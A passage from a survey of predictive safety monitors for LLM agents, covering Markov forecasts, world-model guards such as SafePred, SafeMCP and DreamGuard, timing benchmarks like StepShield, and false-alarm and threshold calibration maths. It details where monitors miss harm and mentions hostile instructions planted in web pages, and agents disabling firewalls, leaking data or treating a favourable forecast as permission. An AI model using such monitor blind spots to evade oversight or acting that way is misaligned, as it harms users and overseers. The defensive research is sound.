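When ProbGuard halted the robot at the strictest threshold, it prevented almost all unsafe behaviour but also stopped most of the tasks that would have succeeded. A monitor that halted runs at random would avoid unsafe outcomes and lose completed tasks in equal proportion. ProbGuard did better than that at every threshold, but only by 11 to 21 percentage points. Its forecast therefore helped identify which runs would go wrong, but not well enough to justify halting the robot each time.

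With the same forecast and θ = 0.9, re-prompting lost 20% of the completed tasks, compared with 82% for halting, because the robot could carry on after a false alarm. Halting at θ = 0.3 left almost the same share of tasks completed as re-prompting at θ = 0.9, but twice as many runs were unsafe. An uncertain early warning is therefore more useful when it triggers a mild response, such as re-prompting.

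Re-prompting can fail because the robot can ignore the warning or not find a safer plan. About one run in seven was still unsafe after re-prompting, compared with one in 38 under the strictest halting rule. That rate may be acceptable when the risk is a broken plate, but not when it is a kitchen fire. A designer could re-prompt first and force a response, such as switching off the stove, only later, as with the two-stage alerts for airline pilots. The results also depend on how well the model responds to warnings, so a newer model might do better than GPT-4o-mini.

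### When nobody defines the states by hand

Both systems depend on people who know which facts matter for safety. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) tested an approach without that knowledge. They rebuilt ProbGuard for ordinary coding and customer-service agents, using the agent's latest type of action, such as searching or editing, as the state. The monitor had to predict whether the agent would fail its task, not whether it would cause harm.

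They measured how often the monitor gave a randomly chosen failing run a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. ProbGuard scored between 0.53 and 0.72 on the five data sets. These were the best scores from 20 settings per data set, with horizons from 3 to 50 steps, so a poorly chosen horizon is unlikely to explain the weak results. The researchers' own method, which also uses details such as message lengths and error rates in each state, scored between 0.70 and 0.94. ProbGuard was a competitor to their method, but the result fits its design, which relies on hand-written statements about safety.

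Cho and colleagues' analysis of SWE-agent, a coding agent, suggests another difficulty for forecasts. Of 1,329 failures, 97% came with an abrupt change in the agent's behaviour instead of a gradual decline. A monitor that waits for risk to build gradually would have little to observe before such a failure. Some states were more common in failing runs from early on, but agents often recovered from them. They identified eight states from which runs could recover, and 95.7% of recoveries took at most two steps. A monitor that halted the agent as soon as it entered one of these states would often stop it just before it corrected itself.

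A new monitor also needs recorded runs of similar tasks. In *SafetyDrift*, the accuracy of next-state predictions levelled off after about 200 runs. These runs may not have to come from the same language model. When Dhodapkar and Pishori repeated some of their tasks with Claude Haiku, the chance of moving from mild to violated was 11.6%, compared with 11.9% for Claude Sonnet, though they had only 19 Haiku runs. Cho and colleagues found stronger evidence in a customer-service benchmark, where a single set of states and transitions covered the runs of four models. That set shows which actions can follow one another, but a monitor also needs the frequency of each transition, which may differ between models.

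## World models that predict an agent's next steps

The Markov monitors forecast only states that someone has defined beforehand. A *world model* predicts how an action will change the agent's surroundings, and can do so even in situations nobody has listed. Monitors use world models in two main ways. Some have a language model write out the likely consequences of an action and compare them with safety rules. Others use a small neural network that summarises the run as a list of numbers, predicts how the proposed action would change those numbers, and calculates risk scores from the prediction.

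### Consequences in words

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent setting up a Python project that needs a different version of Python. The agent changes the version the operating system uses. The code now runs, so a check on the immediate result would approve the change. But other programs relied on the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system.

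SafePred gives a language model the screen contents, the proposed action, the task, the safety rules, up to seven earlier steps and the agent's plan. In a single response, the model predicts how the action will change the screen, how it will affect the rest of the task, and which rules it would break. A fixed formula turns the broken rules into a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent receives an explanation and must propose another action.

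The long-term part of this forecast does not cover a fixed number of steps. Chen and colleagues decided against simulating the future step by step because errors accumulate. An attacker may also plant an instruction at any later point, which a simulation from the present state cannot predict.

The SafePred tests used GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. On the 100 desktop tasks in the OS-Harm benchmark, SafePred raised the share of runs that followed the safety rules from 87% to 99%. On WASP, which plants hostile instructions in web pages, the share rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The SafePred paper classifies every WASP attack as a short-term risk, so the larger gain is not evidence that the system can foresee long-term risks.

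The relevant test of SafePred uses 44 OS-Harm tasks in which the harm is delayed, for example because the agent leaves a password in a script. The agent followed the rules in 41 tasks without a monitor and in all 44 with SafePred. When SafePred ran without its long-term prediction, the number fell back to 41. The long-term prediction may have prevented three violations, which is weak evidence that it helps.

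The paper overstates how much SafePred helped the agent complete these 44 tasks. It gives a completion rate of 35.0%, but that is the rate for all 100 tasks, and 35.0% of 44 is not a whole number. The results for the other 56 tasks imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred, compared with 10 without a monitor and 10 without the long-term prediction.

### Removing dangerous tools in advance

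*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a forecast to limit what the agent can do next. Its monitor runs on the server that provides the agent's tools. When the agent calls a tool, an 8-billion-parameter language model predicts the resulting state and classifies it as safe, critical or unsafe. In a critical state, nothing has gone wrong yet, but at least one available tool could cause serious harm. The monitor hides those tools at the next step. It blocks the current call only if it predicts an unsafe state.

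In one example, an agent gains access to an administrator account and could disable the firewall to keep its connection open. When the tool for disabling the firewall is hidden, the agent opens a single port instead. Hiding the tool resembles the type of shield that gives the agent a list of permitted actions. The monitor looks about two steps ahead, but it doesn't have to predict which tool the agent will choose.

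On ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools, SafeMCP raised GPT-4o's safety rate from 42% to 99%, but the share of tasks it completed both safely and usefully fell from 25% to 22%. Learning to predict consequences contributed to the safety gain. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the safety rate was 98% with a fully trained monitor but 80% when the monitor skipped the training stage that teaches it to predict next states and future unsafe steps.

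The forecast can still miss a danger. In one run, a search for a guest returned an ambiguous result, and the monitor failed to recognise the risk. The agent then tried to email sensitive access records to the wrong person, but the monitor checked that call just before it ran and blocked it.

*Speculative Safety Honeypot* describes a monitor that looks further ahead to catch attacks that spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking turns. While the agent works, small language models imitate it in the background and build a tree of the actions it might take next. Each action the agent actually takes eliminates the branches that don't match it. A detector then judges the whole tree instead of a single step. The abstract reports earlier warnings and fewer false alarms but gives no figures.

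### DreamGuard step by step

Lin and colleagues designed DreamGuard to avoid the cost of writing out consequences. A small language model only converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one step to the next, does the rest:

1. It updates its hidden state with the latest observation.
2. It predicts the hidden state that would follow the proposed action.
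3. From this prediction, it calculates an *immediate-hazard score*, the estimated probability that the action is a hazard step.
4. It also calculates a *prefix-risk score*, which should rise as the run approaches a hazard step.
5. It smooths the prefix-risk scores over time and combines them with the immediate-hazard score.
6. It compares the results with two thresholds, then passes, holds or blocks the action.

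The network simulates only one step. Its longer look-ahead comes from the training targets for its prefix-risk score. The target is 1 at the hazard step. For *d* from 1 to 3, the target *d* steps before the hazard is exp(−(*d* − 1)/1.5), which gives 1, 0.51 and 0.26. Earlier steps have a target of 0. In the customer-feedback case, where the email is the fourth step, the targets for searching the database, reading the emails and saving the file would be 0.26, 0.51 and 1.

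For the smoothing, DreamGuard calculates a running average and the mean of the last few scores. The running average is

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × new score.

With β = 0.5, scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 raise this average from zero to 0.1, 0.25 and 0.525. The plain mean of the three scores is 0.47. Leaving out the weights that DreamGuard gives each part, the combined score is

*S* = 1 − (1 − hazard score)(1 − running average)(1 − recent mean).

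If the immediate-hazard score is 0.1, *S* is 1 − 0.9 × 0.475 × 0.533 = 0.77. The recent steps make the danger appear high, even though the proposed action looks harmless.

DreamGuard blocks the action if the immediate-hazard score alone reaches a threshold. Otherwise it holds the action if *S* reaches a second threshold. The designers set both thresholds from safe runs. For the hold threshold, they record the highest *S* in each run and choose a value that a new safe run from the same source has at most a probability α of exceeding. With 19 safe runs and α = 10%, the threshold is the second highest of the 19 values.

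This limit doesn't hold for other kinds of work. With thresholds set on SafetyDrift's data, DreamGuard flagged 3.7% of safe runs in that data but 29.4% of those in AgentDojo.

### Early intervention needs precursors

DreamGuard intervened before the hazard step in 96.3% of unsafe runs on SafetyDrift's data, but in only 34.8% on ASSE-Security, a collection of security incidents such as data leaks and unauthorised access. The next table compares four benchmarks. An unsafe run counts as flagged if DreamGuard intervened at any point, even after the hazard step.

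| Benchmark | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Average advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 3.63 steps |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 0.33 steps |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 0.27 steps |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 0.61 steps |

The last three averages are below one, which the published formula cannot produce because it includes only runs in which DreamGuard intervened at least one step before the hazard step. Lin and colleagues evidently counted other runs as zero. If so, early interventions on ASSE-Security came 1.4 to 1.8 steps ahead on average, depending on whether the reported average covers all unsafe runs or only the flagged ones.

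In the three benchmarks with short advance warning, most hazards are immediate. Foresight can help only if the harm has precursors, meaning earlier steps that are more common in runs that go wrong. Reading personal data is a precursor of the customer-feedback leak. In an ASSE-Security example, by contrast, an agent upgrading a company's servers calls a monitoring tool and an update manager, as the task requires, and then a tool named FirmwareInfection. DreamGuard's combined scores for the three calls were 0.15, 0.43 and 0.99, and it blocked the third, which a last-moment gate could also have done.

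SafetyDrift's percentages are consistent with a test set of 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, so the 95% confidence interval for its 96.3% figure is about 82% to 99%. Most of the competing monitors' timing figures are instead consistent with 31 unsafe runs, so the comparison may involve different sets of runs.

DreamGuard receives the task instruction, so, like the Markov monitor, it may have recognised the type of task instead of the approaching hazard. Its average advance of 3.63 steps supports this suspicion, because the prefix-risk score had a positive target for only three steps. DreamGuard therefore often intervened at points where the training target was zero risk.

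The combined score does not rise gradually in the paper's example of gradually accumulating risk, in which an agent has to update a vulnerable software package. The score never exceeds 0.34 over seven steps and is 0.007 just before the hazard step. It then jumps to 0.92, and DreamGuard holds the action in time but without advance warning. The supposed hazard was a request to the public index of Python packages, which is a normal part of such an update.

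### What each score contributes

Lin and colleagues removed parts of DreamGuard one at a time and repeated the ASSE-Security test:

| Version | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Intervened before hazard step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.2% | 9.8% | 34.8% |
| No immediate-hazard score | 37.5% | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| No prefix-risk score | 83.4% | 24.9% | 25.8% |
| No smoothing | 70.1% | 10.9% | 34.2% |
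| No predicted next state | 76.1% | 25.4% | 43.2% |
| No memory of earlier steps | 100% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

The immediate-hazard score mattered most. Without it, DreamGuard flagged only half as many unsafe runs. Removing the prefix-risk score, which looks further ahead, reduced early interventions by about a quarter and more than doubled false alarms. Smoothing had almost no effect on how often DreamGuard intervened early.

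Without the predicted next state, DreamGuard scored the current hidden state and flagged about as many unsafe runs as the full version, but far more safe ones. The version without memory intervened early most often because it flagged nearly everything. The DreamGuard paper reports no such comparison for SafetyDrift, where the prefix-risk score should matter more.

Another test compared several monitors on a live agent, GPT-5.1, using 48 dangerous and 52 harmless cases from ASSE-Security. Without a monitor, 9 dangerous cases ended safely and the agent completed 49 harmless ones. With DreamGuard, 35 dangerous cases ended safely and the agent completed 47 harmless ones. TS-Guard, which checks the proposed action without a forecast, had results of 32 and 47. DreamGuard's lead of three dangerous cases over TS-Guard is too small to show that prediction helped. SafePred did worse than both on each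 measure, with 20 and 35.

### Scoring the run so far

*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a whole run will turn out unsafe, without predicting the next state. A language model reads each step of the run, and the monitor compares the model's internal representation of the step with a set of recurring patterns learned from earlier runs. A recurrent network tracks how these patterns change and makes the estimate after every step. The horizon is therefore the rest of the run, however long that is.

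In one example, an agent is setting up an emergency alert when a tool returns contradictory information about how urgent the alert is. The monitor should warn at that point instead of several steps later. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which also scores unfinished runs from a language model's internal states, points out that a verdict on the complete run "comes after the email has been sent".

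TRACES needs only one label per training run, safe or unsafe, so nobody has to mark the hazard step. In safe runs, the network learns to give every step a low score. In unsafe runs, later steps count more, and the training penalises the network if an early step scores higher than a later one. This builds in the assumption that risk rises gradually, which suits the customer-feedback leak better than the abrupt failures that Cho and colleagues found in a coding agent.

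Li and colleagues used ATBench, a benchmark of agents that use tools, to measure how well the scores separated unsafe from safe runs before the runs ended. TRACES reached 82.2, compared with 62.9 for the best competitor and 50 for a monitor that cannot tell safe and unsafe runs apart. However, TRACES raised an alarm before the end in fewer than half of the unsafe runs.

DreamGuard retrained TRACES on SafetyDrift's data for its comparison. On ASSE-Security, the retrained TRACES intervened before the hazard step in 48.4% of unsafe runs, more often than DreamGuard, but it also flagged 36.1% of safe runs. On Agent Security Bench, it flagged only 16.2% of unsafe runs. A score learned from one kind of work may therefore miss most unsafe runs in another.

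### How far ahead forecasts remain reliable

DreamGuard tested horizons of only two and three steps for its prefix-risk score. It chose three because that gave more early warnings without many more false alarms, but it published no figures to support the choice. SafePred tested removing the short-term or the long-term prediction, but neither it nor SafeMCP tested different numbers of steps.

World models for web agents, such as WebDreamer, predict one or more steps ahead to help the agent choose its next action. Chen and colleagues note that this research has focused on completing tasks, with little work on safety, so its results can't establish how far ahead a safety monitor should look.

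Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested look-ahead depth directly by giving language models the beginning of a recorded run and asking whether a particular action would break a safety rule. The action was up to six steps ahead in office workflows and up to three in household tasks, counting the proposed action as step one.

The models often detected a smaller share of risky actions after step one, although the decline was not steady and some models recovered at later steps. Overall accuracy often stayed high because most actions are harmless. If 5% of actions are risky, a model that never warns is right 95% of the time.

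Predicting each intermediate step did not reliably help. At step six, with all the rules available, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate overall when it simulated the intermediate steps, but it detected fewer risky actions than when it judged the sixth action directly. This is consistent with SafePred's design, which avoids step-by-step simulation. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, detected risks at a fairly stable rate across the horizons when it judged actions directly.

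The test is stricter than a monitor requires, because it scores predictions for one exact step. If a model predicts a leak at step four and the leak happens at step five, the model is marked wrong on both steps, even though its warning would have been useful. A monitor mainly has to predict whether harm will occur within the next few steps, and models may be better at that.

### From a forecast to a safer action

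Zhao and colleagues also tested whether forecasts make agents safer. They compared agents without forecasts, agents that could request them, and agents whose actions had to pass a gate similar to SafePred's. In office workflows, the gate raised the safety scores of all four models by 3 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, but task completion fell for three of them. In household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and demonstrably safe rose for one model, from 20% to 33%, and fell for the other three.

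When forecasts were optional, the agents requested them in 25% to 47% of office runs and at most 16% of household runs. Some agents treated a favourable forecast as permission. In one run, an agent received a forecast of zero risk and published material without checking further.

Several variations of the gate help to separate the effect of the forecast from that of blocking. All used Qwen3.5-27B in office workflows.

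| Gate | Safety score | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Normal decision, unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Trial run in a copy of the environment | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The reversed forecast produced the highest safety score because the agent accomplished very little. The unrelated explanations did not change how the gate judged each action, but they gave the agent no useful reason when the gate refused one. They mainly reduced task completion, so good explanations appear to help the agent find another way to finish.

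The trial run replaced the language model's forecast with the observed result of the proposed action. This did not improve safety, and violations still occurred later in the runs. Predicting a single step more accurately is therefore not enough if the agent makes an unsafe choice afterwards or the harm develops over several steps.

### Computing time

In the tests by Lin and colleagues, DreamGuard took 0.02 to 0.03 s per check and TRACES about 0.1 s or less. SafePred took 7.3 to 8.0 s on three benchmarks and 19.4 s on ASSE-Security. Over a run of 100 actions, DreamGuard would add about 2.5 s, while SafePred, at 7.7 s per check, would add about 13 minutes.

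An office agent can wait 7.7 s for a verdict, but a car travelling at 20 m/s would cover 154 m in that time, almost four times its braking distance. A monitor that writes out consequences is therefore too slow for fast physical systems, however good its forecasts are.

Language-model forecasts also take more computation. The gate that Zhao and colleagues tested made the models process 6.3 times as much text in office workflows and 3.2 times as much in household tasks. Much of the extra text came from repeated forecasts and revised actions.

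SafeMCP reduced the total cost of its ToolEmu test from $2.42 to $1.50, because the agent made 382 model calls instead of 584. The monitor cost about two cents. Wang and colleagues attribute the saving to ending dangerous courses of action early, so the saving would probably be smaller on harmless tasks.

A designer could also combine the two approaches by running a small network on every action and a language model only on the actions the network holds. This would resemble the two-stage classifier in Claude Code. If the network held one action in 20, the average check would take about 0.4 s, given the times above. But the language model would never check dangers the network missed, so the network would need a low threshold for holding actions, and the language model would have to clear most of the false alarms.

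## Early warnings, false alarms and measures of timeliness

Any monitor that calculates a risk score needs a threshold at which it intervenes. A low threshold catches more harmful runs, and catches them earlier, but also interrupts more safe ones. Published detection rates are a poor guide to choosing the threshold because they usually count an alarm at any step of a harmful run as a success. In the customer-feedback case, an alarm at the first database search, one just before the email and one an hour after the agent sent it would all count the same. Detection rates also leave out false alarms, so a monitor that raised an alarm at the first step of every run would score 100%.

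### StepShield's measure of timing

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures when a monitor raises an alarm. It contains 9,429 runs of coding agents, each 3 to 20 steps long. The harmful runs cover six kinds of damage, such as sending out secrets, gaining extra permissions and deleting data. Each harmful run has a label marking the *divergence point*, the first step at which the agent departs from its assigned task in a way that causes or risks harm.

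The *early intervention rate* is the share of detected harmful runs in which the first alarm comes at the divergence point or within the next three steps. If a run turns harmful at step 6, only a first alarm at steps 6 to 9 counts as early. The rate leaves out undetected runs, so a monitor that caught one run promptly and missed all the others would score 100%. The last column below gives the share of all harmful runs that the monitor caught in time, which is the early intervention rate multiplied by the detection rate. The results come from 108 harmful and 108 safe runs, based on types of incident not used to develop the monitors.

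| Monitor | Harmful runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Harmful runs caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 pattern rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | 20% |
| 23 categories of constraints | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% | 2% |
| Pattern rules, then GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | 85% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 0.9% | 97% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93% | 5.6% | 93% | 86% |

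The pattern rules search each step for suspicious text, such as commands that often occur in attacks. They caught 86% of the harmful runs, but their timing was no better than chance. Felicia and colleagues report an early intervention rate of 23% for the rules and 24% for an alarm raised at a random step. On average, the rules raised the alarm five steps before anything went wrong, because the same text also occurs in ordinary work.

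The figure for chance may be too low. If run lengths and divergence points follow the distributions the paper describes, a random alarm would fall within the window in roughly a third of runs, and the rules would perform slightly worse than chance.

The combined monitor shows the risk of putting a cheap check in front of a language model to save money. Its rules could raise a final alarm by themselves, and they often did so before the language model had examined the run. Claude Code's first stage is also quick and oversensitive, but it only passes suspicious actions to the second stage, which makes the decision.

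### What counts as early

In StepShield's tests, the monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, so an alarm at the divergence point can prevent all of the harm. An alarm three steps later also counts as early, although by then the agent may have deleted a database. The three-step window therefore suits harm that builds up, such as the theft of computing power. On a larger set of runs, GPT-4.1-mini's early intervention rate was 59% with the three-step window and 34% with a one-step window.

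Warnings before the divergence point get no credit. DreamGuard's alarms on SafetyDrift's data, which came 3.6 steps ahead on average, would mostly count as premature. This rule is reasonable for runs that show no earlier sign of danger, but it means the benchmark measures how promptly a monitor recognizes danger and can't show whether the monitor can foresee it. Foresight may also become harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that agents' visible reasoning, a source of advance signs, is shrinking.

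### How StepShield got its labels

GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote the runs from prompts that specified the task, the violation and the step at which it should begin, so the runs are not recordings of agents at work. A separate language model then looked for the divergence point in each run. According to the appendix, four of the paper's authors reviewed every run where that point differed from the specified step, plus a fifth of the rest. The main text instead describes an expert review of every run. The reviewers agreed closely on the divergence point, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

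Three security engineers who didn't have the labels read 100 harmful runs step by step. Their joint verdict fell within the three-step window in 92% of the runs, so the labelled points are recognisable. But a scripted violation is probably easier to spot than a real agent's gradual drift from its instructions.

The results also vary between sets of runs. On 1,278 runs from the incident types used in development, GPT-4.1-mini detected 62% of harmful runs instead of 95%, and it flagged 36.4% of safe runs instead of 5.6%. The pattern rules flagged only 18.6% of safe runs there. Felicia and colleagues say these safe runs were artificially easy for the rules, which had been developed on the same templates, and artificially hard for the language model. Their explanation for the rules is convincing, but they don't say what made the runs hard for the language model. The 5.6% is therefore an uncertain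 estimate of how often such a monitor would interrupt real work.

### Flagging the decisive error

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to flag the exact step where a run goes wrong. It reads the transcript of a team of agents after every turn and either lets them continue or names the *decisive error*, a step whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. The tasks were maths problems, programming exercises and research questions.

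The data set contains 1,158 successful and 1,114 failed runs. In maths and coding, most failures came from errors that the researchers had inserted into successful runs, so they knew which step was decisive. For runs that failed naturally, GPT-5.4 proposed candidates for that step in five calls and checked them in three more.

The 7-billion-parameter monitor raised false alarms in 4 of 169 successful test runs. In 59.5% of the 163 failed runs, it correctly identified the step where the error occurred. It didn't always do so immediately, because a monitor can wait until the next turn to identify an earlier error. The next table shows when each monitor first raised an alarm in the failed runs it detected.

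| First alarm | AgentForesight | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 2.4% | 30.3% | 50.7% |
| At the error | 40.0% | 47.9% | 38.9% |
| One turn late | 35.2% | 15.5% | 8.3% |
| Later | 22.4% | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| Successful runs with a false alarm | 2.4% | 43.2% | 85.8% |

GPT-4.1 raised the alarm early in half of the failed runs it detected, but it also raised it in most of the successful runs, so its early alarms are weak evidence that it can predict errors. AgentForesight rarely raised an alarm in a successful run, but more than half of its alarms came late. DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised the alarm at the error itself and named the right step in 41.1% of failed runs, compared with 28.8% for AgentForesight. With one extra turn allowed, the two were about equal. Even an alarm at the error comes after the turn is complete, which is too late to stop an email sent in that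 turn.

Late alarms do less damage when the system can return to an earlier step. Zhang and colleagues rewound each failed run to the step the monitor had flagged, gave the agent the monitor's diagnosis and let the run continue. With AgentForesight as the monitor, 65.6% of the failed runs then succeeded, compared with 60.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 44.2% for GPT-4.1. Some might have succeeded on a second attempt without a diagnosis, but the test didn't measure this. It also left out the successful runs that false alarms would have interrupted.

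### Stopping web agents that are going wrong

In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied 2,183 runs in which five models carried out tasks on websites. Their monitor computes two scores. The first is based on counts of repeated actions, loops and errors, and the second on how much the agent's answers differ when it is asked ten times what it would do next. In one run, an agent that had to set a date in January 2030 clicked "Previous Month" twice instead of opening the list of years. The repeated click raised the first score. Two steps later, the ten answers named seven different buttons or fields, which raised the second.

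The training labels had a large effect on false alarms. A failed run often begins with the same sensible steps as a successful one. When the researchers labelled every step of a failed run as failing, the monitor stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs at a threshold of 0.5. When they applied the label only from the *key step* (the first serious error that the agent never corrected) onward, it stopped about 28% at the same threshold. The difference is partly because the two versions estimate different probabilities, so 0.5 isn't equally strict for both.

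Even 28% is a high rate, so Pan and colleagues also measured how many failures the monitor could catch within a fixed limit on false stops. An alarm counted only if it came at or after the key step and before the run ended. When the limit was 5% of successful runs, the best version caught about 24% of failures on one benchmark and 23% on the other. When the limit was 20%, it caught about 44% on both. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same runs on which they reported results.

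A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, marked the key steps. In a comparison on 150 runs, 80% of its choices were within one step of a person's. Pan and colleagues stress that the key step is "not an objectively irrecoverable state", since the agent might still have recovered by a different route.

AgentForesight and the web-agent monitor both predict whether an agent will fail its task, not whether it will cause irreversible harm. The agent that emails raw customer records to the team has completed its task, so neither monitor's training would lead it to flag this. An agent that searches the wrong page until it runs out of steps has failed without harming anyone. The results are useful evidence about timing and false alarms, but the monitors' detection rates don't apply to data leaks or deleted databases.

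### How false alarms add up

A monitor that checks every step has many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a safe step with probability *p* and its errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts a safe run of *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate per step will interrupt about 63% of safe 100-step runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| False alarms per step | Safe 10-step runs stopped | Safe 100-step runs stopped | Safe 1,000-step runs stopped |
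|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | practically all |

In practice, a monitor's errors tend to cluster within runs, because whatever triggers a false alarm at one step is often still there at the next. Clustered false alarms interrupt a smaller share of runs than independent ones would. In the extreme case, if they all fall in the same 1% of runs, the monitor wrongly stops only that 1%.

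The length of the test runs matters for the same reason. StepShield's runs average about 13 steps, and GPT-4.1-mini flagged 5.6% of the safe ones, which corresponds to about 0.45% per step. If errors were independent, a monitor with that error rate would stop about 36% of safe 100-step runs.

The rarer harm is, the less likely an alarm is to be correct. If 8.1% of runs are harmful, as in StepShield's largest test set, about 60% of GPT-4.1-mini's alarms would be correct. That share would fall to about one in 60 if only one run in 1,000 were harmful.

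### Setting the threshold on whole runs

Suppose a designer wants to interrupt at most 5% of safe runs, each up to 100 steps long. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), which concerns image generators, compares the main options. A threshold calibrated for a single step does not guarantee the 5% limit if the monitor applies it 100 times. The designer can instead divide the 5% among the steps and allow 0.05% at each. The 5% limit then holds even if the errors are not independent, but setting such a strict threshold takes at least 1,999 safe runs.

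Calibrating on whole runs is usually better. DreamGuard does this by basing the threshold on the highest score in each safe run. With this method, 19 safe runs are enough for a 5% limit on false alarms, which holds on average over possible sets of calibration runs.

A set of 19 runs may happen to have unusually low scores, which makes the threshold too low. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) therefore also guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence, that the false-alarm limit holds. For a 5% limit with 95% confidence, its formula requires at least 59 successful runs, and with exactly 59 the threshold is the highest score in any of them. A 1% limit at the same confidence requires at least 299.

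All these guarantees assume that future runs resemble the calibration runs, including in length. A longer run has more opportunities to reach a high score, so a threshold set on 20-step runs will stop more than 5% of 100-step runs. The designer also needs separate runs for calibration. *Dream2Discern* (2026), which predicts failures in teams of agents, uses the same training runs to scale its scores and to set its threshold, so its nominal 5% level is not guaranteed.

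### Waiting for more evidence

A monitor can also reduce false alarms by adding up weak evidence over several steps. The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The monitor keeps a running total *S* and updates it at every step:

*S*(now) = max{0, *S*(before) + ln(*p*₁/*p*₀)}.

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the latest observation if the run has started to go wrong, and *p*₀ is its probability if the run is still safe. The monitor raises the alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*.

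Suppose a check flags 10% of steps in safe runs and 50% of steps once a run has started to go wrong. A flagged step adds ln(50/10) = 1.61 to the total, and an unflagged one subtracts ln(90/50) = 0.59. If four steps are flagged, unflagged, flagged and flagged, the total goes from 0 to 1.61, 1.02, 2.63 and 4.24. With *h* = 4.6, one more flag would trigger the alarm. The total never falls below zero, so a long stretch of unflagged steps at the start can't cancel out later evidence of danger.

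*Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) gives the classical bounds for this method. The average time to a false alarm is at least *e*^*h* steps, and the detection delay is roughly *h* divided by the average rise per step after the danger begins. In the example, half the steps after that point add 1.61 and half subtract 0.59, so the average rise is 0.51.

| Threshold *h* | Average time to a false alarm | Approximate detection delay |
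|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | at least 100 steps | 9 steps |
| 6.9 | at least 1,000 steps | 14 steps |
| 9.2 | at least 10,000 steps | 18 steps |

Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds only about 4.5 steps of delay. The simple check alone would interrupt almost every safe 100-step run, while CUSUM with *h* = 6.9 would interrupt at most about 10% of them. Moustakides proved in 1986 that no other method with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay, provided the two probabilities are known.

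But a delay of 14 steps is too long if the harm comes four steps after the first sign. CUSUM suits harm that builds slowly, such as the agent sending out a customer list one name at a time. It can't replace a last-moment gate for a single command that deletes a database.

Improving the score a detector assigns at each step can shorten its delay more than accumulating evidence across steps does. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compared detectors for the point where a language model begins to make things up, all set to the same false alarm rate. Replacing a simple scoring method with a more flexible one shortened the delay by 12.9 tokens. Adding CUSUM, which accumulates the evidence, shortened it by another 4.5.

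Sadhuka and colleagues also add up evidence, but they limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. Their monitor calculates how many times more likely the scores so far are in a failing run than in a successful one. If both probabilities were known exactly, raising the alarm at a ratio of 20 would interrupt at most 5% of successful runs, however long they lasted. In practice, the ratio must be estimated from a few hundred earlier runs, so the researchers set the threshold using whole runs, as described above.

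### What a mistake costs

Whether 5% is the right limit depends on how much harm false alarms and missed failures do, which differs greatly between saving computing time and preventing a leak. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that stops a coding agent when signs of trouble persist, such as a repeated action followed by a failed tool call. It reduced the text the agent processed by 34% but also stopped 13.6% of the runs that needed no intervention. This may be acceptable for the small model in the test, since only 18% of its outputs were correct without the monitor. With an agent that usually succeeds, the same false positive rate would waste far more good work.

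For harmful actions, let *p* be the probability of harm if the monitor does nothing, *H* the cost of the harm, *C* the cost of a needless intervention and *e* the probability that an intervention prevents the harm. Intervening saves *peH* on average and costs (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *eH*).

Suppose a leak of customer data takes 2,000 minutes of staff time to deal with. Blocking an email always prevents the leak, but a needless block wastes 50 minutes. The monitor should block the email when the risk of a leak exceeds 50/2,050, or 2.4%. Asking the user prevents the leak only 70% of the time, but a needless question wastes just 2 minutes, so it is worth asking at any risk above 2/1,402, or 0.14%. A mild intervention can therefore have a much lower threshold than a drastic one, even if it often fails.

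### Warning early and blocking late

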